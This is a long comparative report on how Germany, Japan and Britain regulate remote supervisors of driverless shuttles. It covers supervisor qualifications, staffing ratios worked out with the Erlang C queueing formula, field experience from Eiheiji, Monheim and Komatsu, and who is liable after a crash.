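The draft ordinance was stricter about helpers and would have required them to have a master mechanic's certificate or an engineering or technician's qualification, the same standard as for the people responsible for maintenance. The ordinance needed the consent of the Bundesrat, whose committees gave their arguments in *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022), their recommendations for its session of 20 May.

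The interior committee thought the requirements for supervisors were too weak. It argued that the systems were complex and that, without special requirements, nobody could be confident that a supervisor could oversee them and recognise faults and dangerous places. This is the main argument for requiring an engineer, but the committee proposed a limit of three penalty points, which concerns conduct on the road rather than understanding of the technology. It compared the supervisor with an adult accompanying a young driver, a role open only to adults with no more than one point. It chose three because drivers receive a written warning at four.

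The transport committee argued against demanding the same high qualifications of everyone in the control room. It expected a shortage of engineers once fleets grew, partly because technical inspection bodies would compete for them. It also doubted that the qualifications would make operations safer, since a supervisor is far from the vehicle and cannot change its programming. Staff from public transport control centres could learn the job from the manufacturer and work under an engineer's guidance. The committee saw this as a way to give these employees a future in an industry about to automate.

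The economic committee wanted to relax the rules further, with two years' experience for helpers instead of three and no practical test. It warned that some projects, particularly larger shuttle fleets, might fail because they could not find or afford staff. At a meeting in March 2022, most participants from the states, the transport ministry and the KBA had already agreed that trained specialists could take over parts of the job. The final ordinance adopts the interior committee's position on penalty points and the transport committee's position on helpers.

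The transport committee's point about distance also weakens the case for requiring the supervisor to be an engineer. If a faulty sensor stops a shuttle, an engineer may understand the fault better than a dispatcher, but from the control centre both can do much the same: keep the shuttle where it is, reassure the passengers and send somebody out. Judging whether there is room to pass a parked lorry is closer to a bus driver's work than to an engineer's.

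An engineer is more useful for the investigation that must follow a stop and for deciding whether a vehicle with a degraded camera should stay in service. These are good reasons to have an engineer available, but weaker reasons to have one answer every call. The final rule reflects this fairly well for a large fleet. It places a greater burden on a village with two shuttles, which also needs a qualified supervisor and may have to share one through a service provider.

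The ordinance is much less demanding about knowledge of the vehicle itself. It requires training from the manufacturer but sets no minimum number of hours. The draft, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), came with a cost estimate based on interviews with prospective keepers. They expected each employee to receive eight hours of initial training and at least three hours a year after that, far less than the years a supervisor would spend studying engineering in general. More training on the vehicle might improve safety more than a longer list of degrees would.

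### Japan's three requirements

Japan's draft rules of 2022 did not expressly require supervisors to have a driving licence, as The Legal 500's *Rulemaking developments for Level 4 autonomous driving* pointed out in December of that year. The final rules do not require one either. Under the Kagoshima Prefectural Police circular, an operator may appoint a supervisor who:

1. has not lost the sight of both eyes or the hearing of both ears
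2. can properly use the equipment that the operation plan requires
3. has no other difficulty that would prevent them from carrying out the legal duties smoothly and reliably.

Examiners apply the last two requirements according to the job. If the supervisor will operate a console by hand, they may check that the person has full use of their arms. They ask for a driving licence only if the supervisor will also drive.

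The Legal 500 argued that a supervisor would need some knowledge of traffic rules to meet the third requirement, since the job includes dealing with illegally parked vehicles. The final rules cover this through training. According to the National Police Agency guide for applicants, the operator must teach supervisors the relevant law, the operation plan, the automated system's specifications and the procedure for each duty. Examiners check that the trainers know the subject and that the training is long and frequent enough, but the rules do not specify a number of hours.

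The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism considered the same question for bus, taxi and freight companies. In slides for a panel in the 2022 fiscal year, it suggested that staff who take over a driver's other work should not need a licence or an alcohol check while the vehicle drives itself.

That makes sense for the licence but less so for alcohol. A supervisor does not steer the vehicle, but one who has been drinking may give the ambulance service the wrong address. The police requirement that supervisors can carry out their duties reliably should exclude such a person, but only if someone notices that they have been drinking.

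Because no driving licence is required, the job is open to people who cannot drive for medical reasons and to older people who have stopped driving. However, the operator loses some flexibility, because a supervisor without a licence cannot move a vehicle by remote control. If a shuttle stops in front of a fire hydrant, for example, the supervisor has to find somebody who can move it.

### What Britain has still to decide

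The Department for Transport has asked for evidence on qualifications for remote assistants but has not proposed any qualifications. It has said that remote drivers would need a licence and probably health and background checks.

The department uses the term "remote assistant" for different tasks, so a single standard for all assistants would be difficult to set. One assistant might tell the driving system that an object in the road is a cardboard box, while another suggests a path around a crashed van and into the opposite lane. The second task requires a driver's judgement. Britain could copy the German rule for helpers and require a licence only from assistants who deal with manoeuvres, without also requiring an engineering degree.

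| | German supervisor | German helper | Japanese supervisor | British remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical qualification** | Engineering degree or technician's certificate | None | None | Undecided |
| **Work experience** | None | Three years | None | Undecided |
| **Driving licence** | Always | To drive or approve manoeuvres | To drive | Undecided |
| **Training** | From the manufacturer | From the manufacturer, every year, with a practical test | From the operator, with content set by law | Undecided |
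| **Penalty points** | Three at most | No limit in section 14 | No limit in the supervisor rules | Undecided |

### No fixed staffing ratio

Neither section 1f of the German Road Traffic Act nor section 14 of the AFGBV limits how many vehicles one supervisor may be responsible for at the same time.

The cost estimate of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr assumes that a keeper has four vehicles and trains ten employees for each operating area. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, once holidays and sickness are counted, so the ten could mean two people on duty at a time rather than ten people supervising four vehicles. The ministry also expected public transport companies to give the work to their existing control centres, whose staff have other duties.

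German authorities can still control staffing indirectly. Besides the keeper's proof that deactivation and manoeuvre approval are possible at all times, the authority can ask for more information, such as a staffing plan, and attach conditions to its approval. It must withdraw the approval if it learns that the keeper can no longer guarantee these functions.

It is unclear how far "at all times" applies to staffing. A very literal reading would require one supervisor for every vehicle, because a supervisor busy with one shuttle cannot approve a manoeuvre for another at the same time. That can hardly be right, since the Bundesrat committees changed the draft with larger fleets in mind. But the phrase would mean little if a keeper could put one person in charge of 500 vehicles just because the radio link worked.

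The draft would also have required the authority itself to establish that a supervisor could intervene at all times. The transport committee called this unrealistic, because officials could not predict everything that would happen once the vehicles were running, and was content to rely on the keeper's proof. The committee also pointed out that the draft set no deadline for a supervisor to reach a broken-down vehicle, and the final text does not set one either.

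A German testing permit, by contrast, requires a technical supervisor to be on site and the operation to be permanently monitored, which in practice makes it hard for one person to supervise several vehicles.

In its July 2020 roadmap, which the National Police Agency reproduced in slides the following year, the Japanese government expected one person to remotely operate or monitor one or several vehicles. The permit rules make it possible to supervise several at once, since the supervisor does not have to keep every vehicle on screen.

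The rules set no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, but the police can judge each operator's staffing. The operation plan must state how many supervisors are available, how their shifts work and what equipment they have. Examiners then consider whether the supervisors can carry out their duties. An operator also needs new permission to change the number of vehicles, so it cannot simply add more under the same supervisor. Because the outcome depends on the examiners' judgement, two prefectures could reasonably accept different ratios of vehicles to supervisors for similar services.

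A draft checklist for driverless vehicles at Japanese airports, on the transport ministry's website, comes closer to a numerical rule. The operator must have at least two staff if a supervisor who watches several vehicles also goes out to incidents, but the checklist sets no minimum if somebody else goes out. This is presumably because a supervisor who leaves to deal with one vehicle can no longer watch the others. The checklist does not apply to public roads, but a small bus company would have the same problem.

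In Britain, the Department for Transport asked which factors should determine a limit on how many vehicles a remote assistant may handle at once, but did not propose a limit. Since remote assistants' help should not be safety critical, an overworked assistant should cause delays but not crashes, provided the vehicle works properly.

### Calculating the workload

The number of supervisors a fleet needs depends mainly on the request rate and the handling time. The request rate is the number of requests for help per vehicle per hour. The handling time is how long a supervisor is occupied with one request, from opening it to being free for the next. The offered load is the average number of supervisors who would be busy if no request had to wait. It equals the number of vehicles multiplied by the request rate and the handling time in hours.

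A hypothetical fleet of 30 vehicles, each making one request every two hours, would make 15 requests an hour. If each request takes four minutes, they add up to 60 minutes of work an hour, which is an offered load of 1.

One supervisor is not enough because requests arrive irregularly. A supervisor cannot use idle time to answer requests that have not yet come in, and has no spare time to catch up after several arrive close together, so the queue tends to grow without limit.

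Telephone engineers developed a formula for this problem, known as Erlang C. It gives the probability that a request has to wait because every supervisor is busy. If *a* is the offered load and *c* the number of supervisors, and *c* is greater than *a*, then:

**Probability of waiting = B ÷ (S + B)**

where

**B = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)**

and S is the sum of aᵏ ÷ k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

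For two supervisors and a load of 1, B is (1 ÷ 2) × 2 ÷ 1, which equals 1. S is 1 + 1, or 2. The probability of waiting is therefore 1 ÷ 3. The average wait over all requests, including those answered immediately, is:

**Average wait = probability of waiting × handling time ÷ (c − a)**

With two supervisors this is a third of four minutes, or 80 seconds. The requests that do have to wait spend an average of four minutes in the queue. A third supervisor makes a large difference:

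| Supervisors for 30 vehicles | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests | Requests that wait over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The queue keeps growing | No stable average | No stable figure |
| 2 | 33% | 80 seconds | 10% |
| 3 | 9% | 11 seconds | 0.7% |

If the service runs for 16 hours a day, it produces 240 requests. With two supervisors, about 23 of those requests wait more than five minutes. A third supervisor reduces that to about two. Which staffing level is acceptable depends on where the vehicles stop, because a five-minute wait is a nuisance in a lay-by but a serious problem across a tram line. An operator or regulator has to choose an acceptable wait before using the formula to calculate a staffing ratio.

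### Why one ratio does not suit every fleet

Two supervisors for 30 vehicles is a ratio of 15 to one. A law could simply adopt that figure as a maximum, but the same ratio gives very different results in fleets of different sizes:

| Fleet | Supervisors | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vehicles | 1 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 30 vehicles | 2 | 33% | 80 seconds |
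| 60 vehicles | 4 | 17% | 21 seconds |

A larger team is more likely to have somebody free when a request arrives. A fixed ratio of vehicles to supervisors would therefore be too lenient for small operators or too strict for large ones. Small operators could avoid this problem by sharing a control centre.

The result also depends on handling time. Four minutes may be enough to look at a camera image and approve a route round a parked van, but a German supervisor also has to contact the passengers after a stop, investigate its cause and record the findings. If this takes eight minutes in all, the load for 30 vehicles doubles to 2, and two supervisors can no longer keep up. Requests would wait over three and a half minutes on average with three supervisors, and about 42 seconds with four. Better software for writing reports might therefore reduce staffing needs more than a small improvement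 in the driving system.

The request rate matters just as much and is even less certain. Prospective keepers told the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr to expect at least 25 fault messages a week from four vehicles running seven days a week. If each vehicle runs for 12 hours a day, that is about one message per vehicle every 13 hours of operation, or roughly a seventh of the rate assumed above. At that rate, one supervisor who spends four minutes on each message could handle 30 vehicles with an average wait of about 42 seconds.

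The figure offers only limited reassurance. The ministry used it to estimate the cost of writing reports, and it may leave out passengers' questions and routine manoeuvre approvals. It was also a minimum, given by people who mostly had not yet run such a service. It does show how much the number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on measurements from the actual vehicles and route.

Some requests also require someone to go to the vehicle. Suppose one in 20 does, and each trip takes an hour including travel. The assumed fleet would then need 0.75 trips an hour, enough to keep one person busy 75% of the time. With only one person available, a vehicle would wait an average of three hours before that person could set off. With two, the average wait would fall to about ten minutes. A company with plenty of supervisors could therefore still leave vehicles stranded if it had too few on-site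 staff.

### When ten vehicles ask at once

Erlang C assumes that vehicles' requests are independent of each other and arrive at a steady average rate. These assumptions are reasonable when one shuttle meets a parked lorry and another, across town, has a passenger who will not close the door, but they fail when the same event stops several vehicles.

If a power cut turned off the traffic lights in part of the city and ten vehicles requested help at once, two supervisors spending four minutes on each vehicle would need 20 minutes to help them all, even if the other 20 vehicles needed no help in the meantime. The last two vehicles would wait 16 minutes for a supervisor, and the average wait would be eight minutes.

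Adding a third supervisor cuts the average wait on an ordinary day from 80 seconds to 11, but shortens the time needed to clear the ten requests only from 20 minutes to 16. Starting on all ten immediately would take ten supervisors, who would have almost nothing to do for the rest of the week.

A long-term average hides this problem. If the power cut happens once a month, its ten requests barely change the monthly request rate, so the formula still predicts short waits. The operator needs a separate calculation for the worst event it wants to be able to handle.

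Delays can also produce more requests. A shuttle that waits 16 minutes in a narrow street may block the shuttle behind it, which then sends a request too. Passengers press the call button again when nobody answers. The formula leaves this out because its request rate is fixed, however long the queue becomes.

In Germany, a network failure could stop all 30 vehicles. Two supervisors, each spending four minutes per vehicle, would need an hour to deal with them after the network returned. Perhaps one investigation of the cause could cover the whole fleet and save a lot of time, but somebody would still have to speak to the passengers in each vehicle.

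Operators can prepare for such events without keeping ten people idle. A control centre could sort requests by urgency, so that a vehicle on a level crossing comes before one in a car park. It could play a recorded announcement to waiting passengers, or take some vehicles off the road before a forecast storm. It could also call on reserve staff from other duties. The German rule on helpers makes this last option easier, because a bus company can train its ordinary dispatchers instead of having to find extra engineers during a storm.

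### What the formula assumes about people

In the calculation, a supervisor takes four minutes on average whether they are looking after five vehicles or fifty. A real supervisor who switches to another vehicle has to work out where it is, why it has stopped and what is happening around it. This may take longer in a large fleet, where the supervisor knows each route less well, or after a distressing call about an injured passenger.

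The formula also counts a wrong answer as a completed request. A supervisor under pressure could shorten the queue and the waiting times by approving every manoeuvre after a quick glance. Very low workloads are risky too, because someone who has had nothing to do for two hours may be slow to react to an alarm. The safest staffing ratio is therefore not necessarily the one with the fewest vehicles per person.

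A useful simulator experiment would vary the number of vehicles and the request rate separately. If participants became slower with more vehicles while the total number of requests stayed the same, the cause would be the effort of keeping track of the fleet. The researchers would need to record how long each participant took to open a request and to decide, how many unsafe manoeuvres they approved, and how many safe ones they refused. A few sessions should include ten requests at once. The participants should be people who might do the job, working shifts of realistic length, because students who supervise for half an hour are unlikely to get as tired or bored as control room staff.

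The same experiment could test Germany's engineer requirement if researchers gave engineers and trained dispatchers identical incidents and compared their mistakes. If the engineers did better only at diagnosing faults, that would support having one engineer back up a team of helpers. If they also made fewer mistakes when approving manoeuvres, the interior committee's concern about complexity would look stronger. The yearly test for German helpers already includes simulated malfunctions, so manufacturers have some of the material needed, but the ordinance does not require the test to include simultaneous requests from several vehicles.

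Germany can collect some of the missing figures from vehicles on the road. Under the AFGBV, a company applying for a testing permit must plan to provide data on the number and timing of manoeuvre approvals, along with the weather and the software version. These data could give a first estimate of how often vehicles request approval and, depending on how companies record the times, how long approvals take. The KBA may use the data to develop the rules, but must delete them once the government has finished evaluating the Act.

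The figures will need some adjustment before anyone uses them to set a staffing ratio. A supervisor on site during a test already knows why the shuttle has stopped, while someone in a control centre overseeing 14 other vehicles would have to find out first.

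## What services on the road have shown

The best-documented case of one person supervising several driverless vehicles is in Eiheiji, a Japanese town of about 18,000 people, where converted golf carts carry visitors along an old railway line. German automated buses have carried far more passengers, but no German service seems to have run yet with only a remote supervisor in charge. In London, no driverless passenger service had started by October 2026.

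### One person for three carts

The Eiheiji carts follow a magnetic guide wire along a path for cyclists and pedestrians. The government chose the town as a test site in March 2017, according to NLI Research Institute (2021), and a public research institute, AIST, developed the system there. The service then gave up its on-board staff in stages:

1. In December 2020, one remote operator began running three carts on a two-kilometre stretch of the path. Safety staff sat in the back seats to look after the passengers, but did not drive, as MLIT's outline of the trial service explains.
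2. In March 2021, the transport ministry approved the carts as Level 3 vehicles, and they began running with nobody from the operator on board. The remote operator still had three carts. MLIT's summary of the approval notes that this person no longer had to watch the surroundings constantly, but they did have to take over in an emergency.
3. In May 2023, the service moved to Level 4 under Japan's first permit.

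The plan for Level 4 was again one supervisor for three carts, according to Jiji Press' *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023). The permit covers four carts, three in service and one spare, according to METI's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023). Staff followed the first Level 4 journeys from a remote-monitoring room on 21 May 2023, according to METI's *Automated Driving Mobility Services Configured with a Level 4 System Start* (2023). Regular service was due to begin a week later.

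One person therefore still looked after three carts at Level 4, although the job was easier than at Level 3, where two carts could have needed that person to take over at once. Without that problem, one person could presumably look after more carts, but this could not be tested at Eiheiji because the route had only three.

The carts also run in about the easiest conditions a public route can offer. They travel at no more than 12 km/h and may not run at night, on frozen ground, or in rain, snow or fog heavy enough to hide pedestrians from their sensors. They also may not run when an emergency vehicle is on the path, so the supervisor should rarely have to get a cart out of an ambulance's way.

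Only 1,348 people had used the Level 4 service in Eiheiji by April 2024, according to Arab News' *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024). The service runs only at weekends and on public holidays and had been closed for several months, so this works out at roughly 20 to 25 passengers per operating day. Eiheiji shows that one person can supervise three slow carts on a quiet path, but it is weak evidence that one person could supervise three buses in a city centre, where passengers, parked cars and police officers would all take up the supervisor's time.

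### A bicycle pedal at 4 km/h

On 29 October 2023, a cart carrying four passengers hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The cart detected the contact and made an emergency stop by itself. The service had been suspended by the next day, according to AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended*.

According to The Japan Times (2023), the town's investigation found that the cart's camera had failed to recognise the bicycle, although its other sensor unit had recognised it. The town improved the carts' visual recognition, and the service resumed in March 2024. The service would have closed for part of the winter anyway, so it probably lost about two months of operation because of the accident.

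The Japan Times' account of the stop does not mention the supervisor, who probably could not have prevented the contact. A cart moving at 4 km/h covers just over a metre a second, so the supervisor would have had only a second or two to look at the right cart, notice the pedal, realise that the system had missed it and press a button. Improving the camera was a better remedy than adding a second person to the monitoring room.

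It remains puzzling that the cart kept moving even though one of its two detection systems had found the bicycle. A vehicle could report such a disagreement to its supervisor before a collision. But stopping for every disagreement might make the service unusable if one of the systems often reports objects that are not there.

### What Eiheiji wanted its supervisor to do

A year after the service started, the Level 4 carts could not cross intersections, for technical and legal reasons. A town official told Jiji that the permit system needed some flexibility, and suggested letting the person managing the operation decide whether a cart may cross.

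This resembles German manoeuvre approval, but that is meant for unforeseeable situations, and an intersection is known in advance. A German authority would probably exclude the intersection from the operating area if the cart could not cross it alone.

The official's idea still has practical merit, because at 12 km/h on a quiet path a cart can wait safely at a crossing until someone has looked at the camera images. But every journey could then depend on the supervisor's judgement. Three carts making several crossings on each trip would keep one person busy, and a slow or careless answer would matter much more than it does now.

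### Twelve permits in three years

By May 2026, Japan had issued 12 permits for Level 4 operation. The Digital Agency's July 2026 roadmap lists permits for Eiheiji, Ota in Tokyo, Kamishihoro, Taki, Hitachi, Matsuyama, Shiojiri (two permits), Osaka, Kashiwa, a route in Tome and Minamisanriku, and Hitachiota. The total is cumulative, so it does not show how many services are running now.

In 2023 the government was aiming for many more, with a target of Level 4 services in at least 40 places by around the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March 2026. By 2024 it had raised the target to 50. More than 60 places ran trials of automated buses, lorries or cars in the 2025 fiscal year, but the Digital Agency concedes that many were short or confined to a small area.

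The permitted bus service in Matsuyama is modest. Its operator, Iyotetsu Bus, described it at a 2025 symposium. The line is about 800 metres long, according to the Japan Transport and Tourism Research Institute's newsletter *運輸総研だより* (2025), and the bus stops only at the two ends. The bus reaches 35 km/h, almost three times the speed of the Eiheiji carts.

The number of permits also does not show how many services rely on remote supervision, since the supervisor may be on board. A service with an on-board supervisor saves no staff and provides no evidence about supervising several vehicles remotely.

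In March 2026, the government selected 13 areas for concentrated support, with the aim of turning trials into lasting services. The Digital Agency interviewed the people running these projects and found that humans still step in at many of the same kinds of place:

- bus turning areas in front of stations
- right turns at junctions, which cross oncoming traffic in Japan
- parked vehicles that block part of the lane
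- encounters with bicycles.

None of these is rare. A route with one difficult right turn needs someone on board who can drive on every trip, even if the software handles the other 99% of the distance. The operator can improve the vehicle, add roadside sensors that detect traffic round the corner, or change the route. Until one of these changes works, the driver stays on board and the staffing ratio is one person per vehicle.

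The mobile signal was also weak in places on some of the routes, and sending video from several vehicles at once may need more upload capacity than the network has. The communications ministry's trials in the 2025 fiscal year tested remote monitoring in cities, on congested networks and in heavy snow. The technical results were reasonably good, according to Mitsubishi Research Institute's *令和８年度 総務省 地域社会DX推進パッケージ事業 自動運転レベル４検証タイプ 公募説明会* (2026), a briefing for applicants to the next round. The trials did not settle how to organise day-to-day monitoring or how to make it affordable elsewhere.

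The ratio matters so much because of cost. In many of the 13 areas, vehicles, systems and staff together still cost more than an ordinary bus with a driver. An adult ride in Eiheiji costs 100 yen, so even if all 1,348 early users had paid for a return trip, the income would have been about 270,000 yen, roughly one month's pay for one employee. The operator told Jiji that fares fell far short of its costs, and was considering charging passengers extra for a video service.

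The Digital Agency wants one person to monitor several vehicles and eventually several dozen. The government has a target of 10,000 automated service vehicles by 2030. If all of them ran at once, they would need more than 3,300 supervisors on duty at Eiheiji's ratio, or about 330 at 30 vehicles per supervisor. No Japanese service with a published ratio has come close to 30 vehicles per supervisor.

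### Accidents with a driver on board

A minor accident in the city of Komatsu suggests that a driver on board during a trial may not have time to correct the software's mistakes.

On 13 May 2026, an automated bus from Komatsu airport touched the kerb with its left front corner in the turning area at the railway station. It was running at Level 2, at which the driver is fully responsible and must watch the road. The driver stopped the bus by hand only after the contact. There were no passengers, and the driver was unhurt. The automated system had steered too late, according to log data reported in Komatsu City's first notice of the accident (2026).

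The scrape injured nobody, but the city withdrew the bus, and a replacement vehicle took over the service. Investigators inspected the steering from the wheel to the tyres, then spent several days re-enacting the accident at the depot and at the station. On 28 July, eleven weeks after the accident, Komatsu City published a follow-up report (2026) covering the investigation and the return to service.

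A driver sitting behind the wheel could not prevent this contact. Someone in a control centre, with a delayed picture and other vehicles to look after, would have had even less chance. This supports the requirement in all three laws that the vehicle drive safely without a person ready to correct it. A low accident rate with drivers on board is also weaker evidence of the vehicles' own safety than it seems, because it is unclear how many accidents the drivers prevented.

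The transport ministry (MLIT) has collected other examples from the trials it supports. Its 2025 briefing for local project committees, *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介*, counts one incident connected with the automated driving functions in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. The ministry attributes the rise to the growing scale of the trials and warns that the figures are not a national total. Calculating an incident rate would also require the distance driven.

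The causes are more informative than the totals. In one example, sudden acceleration made a passenger fall. In another, the system misjudged where a collision was possible, and the bus touched another vehicle. In two others, drivers made mistakes when switching between automatic and manual driving, one because they were looking away and the other because they trusted the system too much. Removing the driver would prevent those two mistakes, but a remote supervisor could also look away or trust the system too much.

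An earlier list of accident causes from Japanese trials includes communication delay and errors in locating and controlling the vehicle (Kobo, 2022, *Efforts of Road Transport Bureau, MLIT For the Realization of Automated Driving*).

### Why German tests say little about remote supervision

Section 1i of the German Road Traffic Act lets the KBA grant testing permits for vehicles still in development, without the full operating permit that a regular driverless service needs. But a technical supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle throughout the test.

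"On site" does not expressly mean inside the vehicle, so a supervisor beside the route or in a car behind might be enough. Unlike a supervisor in a control centre, that person can see the road directly, does not depend on a mobile network and can reach the vehicle in moments. A successful test under section 1i therefore shows that the driving software works on a certain route, but not whether one person can handle requests from ten vehicles or how long passengers wait for help.

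The rule makes sense for an unfinished vehicle, but it becomes a problem at the end of testing, when a company has plenty of experience with its software and hardly any with its control room. An intermediate stage could help, in which supervisors work from the control centre and handle every request while a colleague stays on site and steps in only if needed. Section 1i already allows this, though the company would have to pay both people.

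*9 Jahre Testmodus* (Kellerhoff, 2026) traces the history of Germany's two best-known shuttle lines, both of which opened before the 2021 Act. Bad Birnbach, a Bavarian spa town, opened the country's first autonomous bus line on public roads in October 2017. It carried more than 110,000 passengers before the service ended in late 2024. Monheim, a town between Düsseldorf and Cologne, started its service about two years after Bad Birnbach, using five shuttles from the French manufacturer EasyMile. They linked the old town with the central bus station and carried about 120,000 passengers as part of ordinary public transport.

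The town of Monheim kept an operator on board every shuttle until the service ended on 28 September 2025. The shuttles could technically reach 45 km/h, but their approval limited them to 16 km/h. They covered more than 300,000 kilometres in service, which takes at least 18,750 hours at that speed, so the town needed about one operator hour for every six passengers. An ordinary bus driver could easily carry more than six people in an hour.

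The Monheim shuttle service showed that residents will use an automated shuttle and that a town can fit one into its timetable. Despite its high mileage, the service provided no evidence about remote supervision.

In Hamburg, the Volkswagen subsidiary MOIA runs automated ID. Buzz vans in the ALIKE project. If the vans run on a testing permit, section 1i requires a supervisor on site there too. The American robotaxi company Waymo announced in September 2026 that it would begin test drives in Munich and wanted to open a commercial service to the public towards the end of 2027, according to *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026). It will need a passenger transport licence as well as the approvals under the Road Traffic Act.

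As of late November 2026, no German passenger service appears to have run on public roads with only a remote technical supervisor. Kizilirmak describes the country's Level 4 services as "mostly" at the testing and pilot stage, which allows for an exception, but neither Kizilirmak nor Kellerhoff names one. Kugoth (2026) reports in *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV* that a Berlin start-up already runs cars without a safety driver in Tallinn, using Hyundais converted with a roof-mounted kit of sensors and computers. The company's on-demand services in Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg are still only planned.

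### Law, technology or money

On 20 November 2026, the Bundesrat adopted a resolution calling for larger model regions, including some that cross state borders, to help automated services move from testing into regular operation. The Bundesrat also wants public funding concentrated on this goal. Lower Saxony and Saarland proposed the resolution, which puts pressure on the federal government but does not change the law.

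The resolution came more than five years after the Act that allowed driverless vehicles. People inside and outside the industry explain the delay differently.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, puts much of the blame on procedure. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) proposes changes to the ordinance that would simplify approvals, stop authorities from checking the same things twice and make clear who is responsible for what. Bitkom's earlier *Autonomes Fahren in Deutschland* (2024) raised the more basic complaint that it was unclear whether the autonomous system or the technical supervisor had the same legal status as a human driver. Switzerland, by contrast, was preparing to transfer a driver's duties to the vehicle's keeper.

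Kizilirmak views the same approvals more favourably and sees the slow pace as a sign that the law is working as intended. The law is designed to put testing and proof of safety before rapid growth, so it is unsurprising that most projects are still pilots.

Other sources point to the supply of vehicles. According to Kellerhoff, EasyMile's withdrawal from passenger transport played a decisive part in ending both the Bad Birnbach and Monheim lines. No reform of the approval process could have replaced the manufacturer's software support. *Autonomes Fahren in China, Amerika und Europa* (Hauslbauer, 2025), a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, lists the availability of technology and vehicles on the market among the main challenges, along with financing and business models.

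Germany has spread its funding across many small projects. Bitkom's *Autonomes Fahren skalieren* (2025) argued for three to five model regions instead, with 2026 and 2027 for preparation and the first test fleets. The federal transport ministry has since offered up to 14 million euros for projects in public transport and freight, as VerkehrsRundschau's *Bund fördert autonome Fahrzeuge mit 14 Millionen Euro* reports. A few large fleets would also provide more evidence about supervision than dozens of projects with two shuttles each, because a control room with two shuttles rarely gets two requests at once.

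Technology and cost probably explain most of the delay so far. Japan's law does not share Germany's requirement for an engineer, but most Japanese projects are also stuck at the trial stage. The manufacturer's departure also explains the end of the two older German lines better than the ordinance does.

But the Berlin start-up's cars are evidence for Bitkom's view. The company runs without a safety driver in Estonia but not yet in Germany, which is hard to explain by its software alone. Easier roads or a keener customer in Tallinn might explain some of the difference. Waymo's plan for Munich will be a better test, because the company already has a system that works commercially in the United States. If it has vehicles ready in late 2027 and is still waiting for approvals, the procedural explanation will look much stronger.

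### Britain before its first results

A vehicle running under a British passenger service permit could still have a safety driver behind the wheel, because Part 5 of the 2024 Act also covers vehicles being trialled to develop self-driving.

The most direct British work on staffing is a project in Solihull, near Birmingham, studying how many automated vehicles one person can monitor. According to TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor*, the borough council leads the project, and its partners include the shuttle maker Ohmio, the regional transport authority, the National Exhibition Centre and Coventry University. The results could help the Department for Transport, which has not yet proposed a limit.

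A ratio from Solihull would need careful interpretation because safety staff, if they stay on board during the research, may solve small problems before the control room staff hear of them. For example, they may help a passenger who cannot find the door button.

### Planned and achieved ratios

Announcements often mix the number of vehicles that one person supervises now with the number a company or government hopes for. The services with known figures look like this:

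| Service or plan | Person responsible | Vehicles per person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiheiji, December 2020 | Remote operator, with safety staff in the carts | 3 | In service |
| Eiheiji, from March 2021 | Remote operator at Level 3, no staff in the carts | 3 | In service |
| Eiheiji, from May 2023 | Remote supervisor at Level 4 | 3 | Planned ratio; the permit has three carts on the route |
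| Monheim, until September 2025 | Operator on board | 1 | In service |
| Komatsu, May 2026 | Driver on board at Level 2 | 1 | In service |
| Japanese government's aim | Remote supervisor | Several, later several dozen | Planned |

The highest ratio in the table that a service has run is three to one, using carts that travel more slowly than a jogger.

Operators need intervention rates to calculate their staffing, but these figures are even scarcer. The accounts of Eiheiji by METI, The Japan Times and Arab News do not mention how often the supervisor spoke to a passenger, ended an operation or sent somebody out. The Digital Agency's list of difficult places for automated vehicles gives no counts.

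Companies have reason to keep their intervention rates private, because a high rate puts off customers and investors. Even published rates can mislead if each company chooses what to count. A shuttle that waits eight minutes behind a delivery van until the van drives off needs no intervention, but its passengers would have had a better journey if a supervisor had helped after one minute. A permit authority could avoid this by asking every operator for the same four numbers: hours driven with nobody on board, requests for help, time until the vehicle moved again, and trips by staff to the scene.

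## Who pays after a crash

Suppose a supervisor looks at the camera images and lets a driverless shuttle cross the solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, as in the earlier German example. Halfway past the lorry, the shuttle hits an oncoming cyclist, who breaks a hip, misses six months' work and needs a new bicycle.

In Germany, Britain and Japan, an injured cyclist can claim compensation without proving that the supervisor or anyone else made a mistake. The vehicle's insurer will normally pay. The supervisor's conduct matters later, if the losses exceed a legal limit or the insurer wants to recover what it has paid.

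| | Germany | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liable first** | The keeper, with a direct claim against its insurer | The vehicle's insurer | The person who runs the vehicle, with a direct claim against the compulsory insurer |
| **What the cyclist must prove** | The vehicle's operation caused the harm | The vehicle at least partly caused the accident while driving itself | The vehicle's operation caused the injury |
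| **Limit for injuries** | €10 million per accident, more if many passengers are hurt | None | None on liability, but compulsory insurance pays at most ¥40 million per victim |
| **The bicycle** | Covered, within €2 million per accident | Covered, within £1.2 million per accident | Not covered by the special rule for injuries |

### The German keeper's liability

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz text), the keeper must compensate people whom the vehicle injures in operation and pay for property it damages. This liability is strict, so the keeper must pay even if it maintained the vehicle perfectly and hired excellent supervisors.

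The keeper is not liable if force majeure caused the accident. German courts interpret this narrowly, as an outside event so unusual that no reasonable precaution could have prevented the harm. A software fault does not qualify, because it comes from the vehicle itself.

The cyclist can claim medical costs, lost earnings, the cost of any lasting needs and compensation for pain. A court can reduce the award if the cyclist was partly to blame, for instance by riding at night without lights. The cyclist must report the accident to the keeper within two months of learning about the damage and who is liable. Missing the deadline does not affect the claim if the keeper already knows about the accident, as the keeper of a supervised shuttle almost certainly will.

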